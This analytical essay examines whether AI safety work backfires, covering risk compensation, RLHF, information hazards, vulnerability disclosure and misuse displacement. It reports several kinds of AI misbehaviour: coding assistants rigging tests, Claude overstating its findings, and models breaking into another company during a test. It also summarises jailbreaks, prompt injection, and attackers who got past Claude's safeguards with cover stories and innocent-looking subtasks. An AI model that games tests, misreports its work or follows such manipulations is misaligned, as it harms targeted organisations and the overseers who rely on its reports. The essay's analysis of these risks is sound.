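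The developers in Jensen's model adjust their spending gradually, while the states in Stafford and colleagues' model have only a few options and switch between them abruptly. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so the states start out cautious and can become much less so. Highly hostile states may already be deploying the most dangerous version, in which case making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk.

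### What drivers did with safer cars

The best evidence on the size of risk compensation comes from roads. American regulators began to require safer cars in the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He concluded that more deaths among others, such as pedestrians, had offset the reduction in deaths among people in cars, according to Robertson (1977) in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. That would put the offset ratio close to 1, with the remaining harm shifted onto people the rules did not protect.

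Later studies generally found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct protection from safer cars seemed to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from every US jurisdiction and found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths. The reduction was much smaller than the government's safety agency had estimated, but there was no significant evidence that belted drivers were more reckless. A safeguard can therefore save fewer lives than predicted even if people don't respond to it by taking more risks.

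Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said he had never opposed seat belts, and that his critics accepted that drivers respond to safety rules but disputed how much.

Motor racing shows a stronger response. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* reports a 2010 study of NASCAR, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased accidents per race. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than ordinary drivers, who save only a few minutes, because going slightly faster may win the race. Frontier developers are more like racing drivers in this respect. Their accidents could also harm people who never agreed to the risk, much as Peltzman's drivers endangered pedestrians.

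An offset ratio well below 1 is still a reasonable starting guess for AI, since the road studies at least measured how people actually behaved. The guess is less reliable for safeguards that would allow the release of a system much more dangerous than any now in use. Traffic data also can't show how long AI developers take to respond to a safeguard. It may cut accidents this year and encourage a riskier model two years later.

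### Safety techniques that improve the product

The most disputed example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

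In 2022 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to its language model GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success brought in money and alarmed Google. Critics concluded that a safety technique had made language models marketable and so intensified the AI race.

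Christiano replied in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that the effect was probably small. He argued that companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. OpenAI's 2022 results partly support him. Models trained only to imitate good answers beat the original GPT-3, though they lost to models trained with feedback. So RLHF probably made a useful product available somewhat sooner, but we can't attribute all of ChatGPT's success to it.

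A gain in capability can also be mistaken for a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. Several safety scores, including those for truthfulness and ethical judgment, closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after simply training a larger model. Models' knowledge of how to make weapons also rose with capability, so larger models weren't safer in every way. These correlations don't show that safety research improved capability, but they do show that a researcher trying to raise such a safety score may end up working on capability.

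Some safety problems are also product faults. Researchers worry about models that find loopholes in their instructions, and customers dislike coding assistants that rig a test instead of fixing the program. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it advertised that the new models were 65% less likely than an earlier one to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them. A company has commercial reasons to fix this fault, so safety researchers who help may speed up development without making the models much safer than they would have been anyway.

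Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warned that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities or make systems easier to deploy. They thought the danger might sometimes justify not doing the research at all, even alone. The danger varies by field, and they considered shared protocols and methods for verifying what AI developers are doing especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It could do this because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

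The harm a spillover does depends on what it improves. One that lets every developer get more out of the same computing power acts like a fall in the price of computing. In Jensen's model with identical developers, a lower price reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β (above 1 when α and β are equal), because performance then grows faster than developers can make it safe. If θ is lower, cheaper computing makes the outcome safer. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and it may well differ from one danger to another.

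### Warnings that helped to found companies

Concern about AI risk may have sped up development more than any single technique, because it helped create frontier developers. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said the following year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute to speed up AI, but it had since turned to AI risk. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

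Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but he may have been partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop. Founders also have reasons to emphasize safety over money or ambition when they explain their motives.

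Even if OpenAI's founders were sincere, we can't be sure what would have happened without them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA by 2021. Capable chatbots were therefore coming even without OpenAI. But Google didn't offer the public a general-purpose chatbot until after ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI probably made the commercial race start earlier, though nobody can say whether by months or years.

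The three companies also produced a large share of the safety research that critics would want to keep, including much of the work on RLHF and dangerous-capability evaluations. Without these companies, AI might have arrived later, but with fewer people at the leading companies worried about it. Deciding whether the early warnings backfired would require comparing that history with the actual one, which would be mostly guesswork. The founding of the companies shows that a warning can change who builds a technology as well as how carefully they build it.

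### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Safety work can also hasten the release of a dangerous model without improving it or encouraging anyone to take a known risk. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai distinguished problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from those they overlook or can't grasp. Leaders are unlikely to release a model while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving that problem leads to an earlier release, which leaves less time to solve the problems leaders don't see. Dai concluded that work on highly visible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even do harm.

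His examples of visible problems include models that help terrorists make bioweapons and models that say they want humans to go extinct. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he listed hidden ones, such as the concentration of power in an economy run by advanced AI, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if people rely on them for safety research.

Suppose leaders refuse to release a model until researchers solve a visible problem, which they expect to take 24 months, while a hidden problem will take 36 months to solve. The world would then be exposed to the hidden problem for 12 months. If more researchers join and solve the visible problem in 18 months, the exposure lasts 18 months. The faster work prevents no harm from the visible problem, because leaders would have waited for the solution anyway. So if the longer exposure causes any harm, the extra work backfires.

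The argument depends on leaders waiting, and several commenters doubted they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Dai replied to a similar objection by restricting the argument to problems that are likely to delay a release. The narrower argument is harder to refute but covers less safety research.

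Solving a visible problem early has a direct benefit if leaders might not wait for a solution before releasing a model. Suppose the problem would cause 10 harms if a company released its model anyway, and solving it early would add 4 harms from hidden problems if the company would otherwise have waited. If there is a 50% chance that the company would have waited, the early solution prevents an expected 5 harms and causes 2, an offset ratio of 0.4. If the chance is 80%, it prevents 2 and causes 3.2, a ratio of 1.6. The expected harms prevented and caused are equal when the chance is about 71%.

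OpenAI's September pause supports part of Dai's premise, since the company resumed training once it had repaired the failures it could see. But the pause was so short that quicker repairs could have taken away at most a few weeks of work on hidden problems. The argument would matter more for a problem that could delay a release for years. It also leaves out harm that models can do before release, a serious omission now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company during a test.

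The extra time also helps only if someone uses it to work on the hidden problems, and Dai himself expects researchers and funders to neglect them for the same reasons that leaders do. Some of these problems may become obvious as models improve, which would make waiting less important. Others may be hard to study without first solving a visible problem. Dai attributes a version of this last argument to Christiano, who saw RLHF as a step toward aligning systems too capable for people to supervise directly.

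A solution can also be worse than none if it makes people overconfident. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky worried that alignment research might work fine but make people think the problem was closer to solved than it was, so they would move on to other things. One of Dai's commenters worried less about overconfidence than about techniques that make hidden problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Training a model to produce answers that people like may remove the faults they notice while leaving or even encouraging others.

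Dai recommends making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them because leaders would then have a reason to wait. This has the same weakness as the rest of his argument, since leaders who ignore visible problems won't wait for a newly visible one either. Another commenter feared that the advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems toward obscure ones that people had neglected for good reason. Dai left examples out of the original post because he thought most readers would dismiss a truly hidden problem as unreal. Without examples, it is hard for anyone else to check whether a particular problem deserves attention.

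## Warnings and published weaknesses that help attackers

Dai's advice to make hidden problems visible is risky when someone could exploit those problems. A warning meant for company leaders also reaches criminals, and so does a published weakness meant for the people who could repair it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the name "information hazard" to risks like these, which arise from spreading true information.

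### Drawing attention and supplying detail

Some information is dangerous because of its detail. Bostrom called this a data hazard, and his examples were the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. With an idea hazard, a well-prepared team may only need to learn that something is possible, such as a fission bomb, to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when publicity points bad actors to an option they had overlooked, even if information about it was already public.

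Attackers could do harm in many ways, so they have to search for the ones that suit them. Bostrom pointed out that defenders make this search easier when they discuss their greatest vulnerabilities in public. The better defenders have identified those vulnerabilities, the more the discussion helps attackers. Repeating a published fact may therefore still do harm.

News of a 2022 experiment gave readers the idea of using AI to find toxic chemicals, but very little help in carrying it out. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took an AI model it used to design safe drugs and rewarded it for finding toxic chemicals instead. Within hours the model had generated thousands of candidates, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism. But he also cites the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who noted that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that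 they would work.

Drawing attention to a type of attack mainly affects how many groups try it, while publishing details affects how many succeed. Suppose 50 groups would consider a mass attack. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks, using invented figures.

| | 2% of groups try | 4% of groups try |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts succeed | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5% of attempts succeed | 0.05 | 0.10 |

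A warning that doubles the number of attempts adds, on average, 0.01 successful attacks per original attempt if 1% of attempts succeed, and 0.05 if 5% do. The same warning therefore becomes more dangerous as the technology becomes easier to use and a larger share of attempts succeed.

Withholding information also has risks. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can show an adversary that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. AI developers face a similar problem when they hold back a dangerous model, because explaining the decision advertises what such a model can do. Anthropic gave such an explanation when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws.

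Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not settle how common or serious they are. To find out, we need cases that show what an attacker learned and then did.

### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies

The best-known case comes from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed that thieves had taken it from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The computer held a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated April 15, 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he explained, by warning again and again that such weapons were simple to make from ordinary materials.

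The message is good evidence that an attention hazard can be real. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' influence. The books on his list dated from 1921 to 1964, according to an excerpt from The Atlantic in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*, so the information had been available for decades before al-Qaeda became interested in it.

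Al-Zawahiri's statement is much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have ignored these weapons without the warnings. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, give several reasons for doubt. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and al-Qaeda had included a committee for them in the structure it formalized in the early 1990s. Al-Zawahiri's "only" can hardly be true of such weapons in general, though it might be true of biological ones.

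Nobody knows which warnings he meant, either. One suggestion is a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. A photograph of him doing this was allegedly found in Afghanistan. If the appearance caught al-Qaeda's attention, that one image may have influenced the group more than years of sober reports.

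The program that followed was small, with a proposed start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The second, who had only a bachelor's degree in science, had to abandon his laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December, and the program never carried out an attack.

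This failure is less reassuring than it seems, because a war interrupted the second attempt. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the program had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought. The warnings may therefore have caused some expected harm, even though nobody died. They backfired only if they prevented less harm than this, and the message contains no evidence of how they affected the defense.

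Al-Qaeda found such weapons far harder to make than the warnings had claimed. According to Pita and Gunaratna, Aum Shinrikyo also failed to make an effective biological weapon, despite ample money and technology. Its sarin attack in Tokyo killed 13 people. Bergen contrasts the poor record of terrorists' chemical and biological weapons with the gunman who killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The warnings might conceivably have diverted al-Qaeda from something deadlier, but the budget for this work was too small for them to have diverted much. Al-Zawahiri would have had less reason to be interested if the warnings had also explained how hard the work is.

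Similar warnings are now common in AI. Bergen reports that in June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly warned that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. He takes the danger more seriously than he took the fears of the 2000s, partly because the people raising the alarm build the technology. If AI does improve an amateur's chances, these developers have a stronger reason to warn the public, but drawing attention to the danger is also riskier than it was in 1999.

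### When researchers publish software flaws

Computer security offers better data, because researchers can count attacks before and after a publication. The researchers Arora, Nandkumar and Telang start from an attacker's costs and gains. Someone who can launch up to κ attacks pays C₀ for working attack code and c for each attack. A share n of computers has the flaw, owners have patched a share θ of those, and each success is worth ρ. Attacking pays if

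κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀.

Suppose an attacker can launch 10,000 attacks at 5 cents each, a success is worth $1, and 20% of computers have the flaw. Before anyone patches, the attacker expects to earn $1,500 after the cost of launching the attacks, which is enough to cover attack code that costs $1,000. Once half of the owners have patched, the expected earnings fall to $500 and the attack no longer pays. But if publication has cut the price of the code to $300, the attack is still profitable. Publication makes attacks cheaper and helps more attackers learn about the flaw, but it also prompts owners to protect themselves, so we can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

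In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this question using traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

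When Arora and colleagues compared each security flaw with itself over time, publication was associated with about 0.11 more attacks per computer per day, and a patch with another 0.17. Simple averages show the opposite order, with 0.55 attacks for secret flaws, 0.45 for published flaws without a patch, and 0.07 for patched flaws. But the flaws in these groups may differ in other ways.

The paper also compares the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. It estimates that publication adds 0.74 attacks a day and that patching a known flaw removes 0.48. Both estimates appear to depend on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day,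 which is too small to distinguish from chance in such noisy data, and reduces the estimated effect of patching to almost nothing.

The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but after only 16 days if a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues infer that patches give attackers information. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed, then target people who haven't installed the patch. In a model that allowed for the time since publication, patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks, while patching a secret one set off a spike.

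Attackers have become much faster since then. Mandiant, Google's security company, estimated that their average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The honeypot data also cover only flaws that eventually appeared in the public database, 328 in all, so they can't show what would have happened if the finders had never disclosed them.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely at any given time, sped up the spread of attacks and exposed more of the target population. It didn't change the total volume of attacks, but they came earlier in the flaw's life. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*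 (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016), a summary for a general audience, added that the attacks also end sooner.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), used alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. It also found that attacks came faster after immediate disclosure, though their total volume fell slightly.

The same volume of attacks can do more harm if the attacks come earlier, because most computers may be unprotected in the first week and hardly any a year later. Mitra and Ransbotham also found a greater effect in periods when finders reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers know that defenders are then busy. AI may make every period busy. If AI tools find flaws in other companies' software in anything like the numbers Anthropic says it has fixed in its own, those companies may not be able to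 repair them as fast as finders publish them.

Most published flaws still do little harm, because attackers rarely need a new one. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams studied attacks on more than a million computers. For more than two years after an attack, the next one on the same computer and software was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one. Such attackers want a method that takes little effort and works on many targets. A publication that supplies ready-made code for a widespread flaw is therefore far more dangerous than a typical one.

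### Why publication also speeds repair

A vendor can put off fixing a flaw that its customers don't know about. Publishing the flaw removes that option and threatens the vendor's reputation. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in a 2010 study that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Whether publishing a flaw does more good than harm can depend on how quickly it is fixed. Suppose attackers already use a secret flaw once a week and would continue for 50 weeks, making 50 attacks. If the flaw is published, they use it five times a week until the vendor fixes it and everyone installs the patch. That makes 30 attacks if the process takes six weeks, and 100 if it takes 20. In this invented example, publication reduces the number of attacks only if the process takes less than 10 weeks.

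Many people who find security flaws now tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the vendor time to prepare a patch, but the vendor knows that delay will be embarrassing. In an economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu, neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was the best policy, which supports this compromise.

The example assumed that attackers already knew about the flaw. If they didn't know and would never have found out, publication causes all the attacks that follow. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted that finding flaws does measurable good, because it didn't seem to improve software much. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by the think tank RAND, examined more than 200 flaws that had been secret and estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, though it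 drew on a single private collection. In the honeypot data, attackers were already using some of the secret flaws, so not publishing a flaw doesn't reliably keep it from them.

### Attackers who use the disclosure rules

A disclosure law can also help attackers even if they learn nothing from the disclosures. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, claimed to have stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for banks and credit unions. The group then reported the company to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to disclose the breach.

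The group relied on a new rule that gives listed companies four business days to announce a cyber incident once they decide it is material. Most companies did not have to comply until December 18, a month later, so the complaint had little legal force. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its production systems. Still, the complaint brought publicity and showed other extortionists that they could use the threat of a regulator's penalty to press victims to pay.

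Frontier developers could face the same tactic. Someone who steals a model's weights and causes harm with them may create an incident that the developer must report within 72 hours in New York or Illinois. The thief could then demand money to keep quiet. This works only on a developer that has not yet reported the incident and hopes to hide it, so a short deadline limits the blackmail that the reporting duty makes possible. Regulators can reduce it further by treating prompt reports leniently.

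### When knowledge favors the defender

AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about publication from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from the debate about software flaws. Critics used the same analogy to argue against the decision. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that withholding the model was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, partly so that defenders could study it.

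In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research is analogous to disclosing software vulnerabilities. How much a publication helps an attacker depends partly on whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A well-funded state laboratory might have discovered the same thing, and an amateur may not understand it. Publication most helps people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, who are competent enough to apply the result but not to find it.

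Which attackers benefit depends on what researchers release. A new scientific insight helps skilled teams that came close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, since strong ones could write it from the paper. Trained weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether it brings in more people to work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Publishing software flaws helps defenders a lot by these standards, because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Publishing flaws in locks helps much less. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master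 key. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

AI misuse often exploits something that people don't want to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained. Tools that detect artificial voices or text can help, but attackers can train their models to evade a detector, and running one on every call would require a lot of computing power and surveillance. Grover's creators found that articles their detector had missed remained harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them.

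Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They considered only misuse, so other benefits of open science might still justify publishing. GPT-2 was also a poor test of their fears. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

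They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. In their view, researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A strict count of side effects would instead attribute only a month of additional exposure to a paper that appears a month before an equivalent one. That count is right for a single paper. But if every group reasons this way, each can truthfully say that it made little difference, though together they published everything. A journal or professional body that sets a policy for all of them has to consider the combined effect.

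### Can developers repair an AI model?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. When someone publishes one, the developer can train the model to refuse it or add a filter that recognizes it. But the model learned its behavior from examples, so there is usually no faulty line of code to replace, and a slightly different request may work as well as the original. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that a program could generate strings of text that defeated the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. The companies could block the published strings, but not all the others that the program might produce.

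Later defenses stop more attacks, but not all of them. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In its automated tests, the filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but used 23.7% more computing. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Over several days, four of 339 participants got past every level, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on all the questions.

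Publishing a defense may help attackers by showing them how it works. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had reportedly stopped nearly all attempts. The researchers designed attacks for each defense, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. But users benefit from learning that a defense is weak, particularly if they were about to rely on it.

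In a related weakness, prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. This works because language models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month.

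How quickly a repair reaches users depends on who controls the model.

| Weakness | Can anyone fix it completely? | How does a fix reach users? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | Usually | Users or automatic updates install it |
| Jailbreak of a model on a company's servers | Rarely | The company changes it for everyone at once |
| Jailbreak of a model with published weights | Rarely | Each user decides, and old copies remain |
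| Voice fraud | No | People and companies have to change their habits |

A model on a company's servers is in one respect easier to protect than ordinary software, because customers don't have to install updates themselves. This is a reason to tell the company about a jailbreak privately and wait briefly before publishing it. Waiting helps much less when the model's weights are public, because an attacker can keep the old copy forever, and the period of extra attacks in the earlier example never ends. Publishing the jailbreak can't make the existing model safe, but it can still warn other developers not to release a similar one.

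Some researchers publish only the overall result. In July 2026, CTC Sentinel published a study in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models with questions about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. These totals inform governments while giving terrorists almost nothing they can use. Naming the worst models puts pressure on their developers, but it also tells terrorists which models to use. Publishing the names is safest when the developers can still repair those models.

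### What developers publish about misuse

Developers also describe how criminals and spies have used their products. OpenAI has done this since February 2024 and had reported disrupting more than 40 networks by October 2025. It said most of them used AI to speed up old methods and didn't gain new abilities from it.

The most discussed report came from Anthropic in November 2025. It described what the company called the first known large cyber-espionage campaign that AI had carried out largely by itself. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to target about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking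 tasks and told Claude that they were testing defenses for a security company.

Anthropic's report widely publicized the attackers' idea but gave readers little they could copy directly. Anthropic reported that the attackers relied mostly on ordinary security tools, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords or overstated its findings. These admissions probably made the method less attractive, much as an honest account of the difficulties might have discouraged al-Zawahiri.

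Several security researchers complained that the report also gave defenders too little, because it didn't list the internet addresses or other technical traces that a company could look for in its own records. Leaving out detail reduces a data hazard, but it doesn't reduce an attention hazard, and it makes the report less useful to defenders. But these traces help mainly against one group, and they lose their value when that group changes its equipment. The general warning that an AI agent can run most of an intrusion will be useful to defenders for longer.

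Some later attacks look like imitation, but the timing may be a coincidence. Bloomberg, citing the security company Gambit Security, reported in February 2026 that someone had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. That attack began in December 2025, weeks after Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, and this attacker also claimed to be doing legitimate security work. But the espionage campaign itself came to light about three weeks after Anthropic's August 2025 report on a criminal who had used Claude Code to extort data from at least 17 organizations. A state-backed group would hardly have needed that report to think of using Claude Code, and it may well have started before the report came out.

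Attackers can find the same trick independently, since anyone who meets a refusal is likely to try a cover story eventually. A week before Anthropic's November report, Google described users who got past the safeguards of its Gemini model by posing as security researchers or as students in a hacking competition.

Attackers also learn from each other. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. According to Bergen's summary, they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. A group with a personal instructor has little need of a company's report, though a more isolated group might learn from the report that instruction is worth seeking.

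By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published proof that an attacker had copied methods from a developer's misuse report. This is weak evidence that such reports are safe, because attackers seldom write down where they got an idea and investigators rarely obtain the messages of those who do. Developers could look for more direct evidence in their own records, such as users pasting a misuse report into a chatbot and asking for help repeating what it describes.

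In the meantime, developers can publish some of the information and share the rest privately. In August 2025, Anthropic published a general account of the extortion case and said it had shared technical traces with relevant partners. This keeps the most usable details away from criminals, but also from any hospital or small company that isn't a partner.

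## Access limits that displace misuse or hold back defenders

Developers can restrict access to a model as well as to a misuse report. They can offer the model only to organizations they trust, or offer it to everyone but have it refuse certain requests. Like locks and police patrols, these limits block an offense in one place without changing anyone's wish to commit it. Criminologists have long worried that blocked crime will therefore move to another place, time, target or method, which they call displacement. They have also found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the area a measure protects.

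### How often blocked crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding, such as stronger locks. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27%. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the sizes of the effects. In these studies, displacement, when it occurred, cancelled only part of the reduction in crime.

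These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish it. But later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, for example, covered 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and found that displacement was not common.

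Offenders often give up when blocked because an alternative takes effort or seems risky. In interviews from the 1980s, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them, and some put it down to bad luck and gave up crime for the day. Offenders may also overestimate a measure's reach. When a scheme in Liverpool protected some homes against burglary, nearby homes outside the scheme benefited too.

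AI misuse probably moves more easily than crime does. A burglar who tries a new neighborhood has to travel there and learn its risks, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds. Displaced misuse may also be harder to see. Most of the crime studies looked for displacement close to the protected area, but when an attacker switches to a model on their own computer, the first developer has no record of what they do there.

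Even so, displacement usually cancels only part of a limit's benefit. Suppose a developer blocks 100 misuse attempts that would have succeeded. Forty are retried on another model, where half succeed. The limit prevents 100 harms on the developer's model, but 20 occur on the other one, so the net reduction is 80 and the offset ratio is 0.2. The table shows how the result changes as these invented figures vary.

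| Attempts that move | Share that succeed elsewhere | Harm per success elsewhere | Net reduction | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 100% | 1 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 50% | 1 | 55 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 50% | 6 | −20 | 1.2 |

Displacement can make a limit backfire only if misuse does more harm after it moves, as in the last row. This could happen if the first developer monitors its users and the second doesn't. An attacker might then carry out six attacks through the second developer, when the first would have closed the account after one.

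### How long a limit can hold

How often displaced attempts succeed depends on the best model attackers can still get. They could use a rival company's model, but the rival can add its own limits. Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are a more lasting alternative.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to 10 months.

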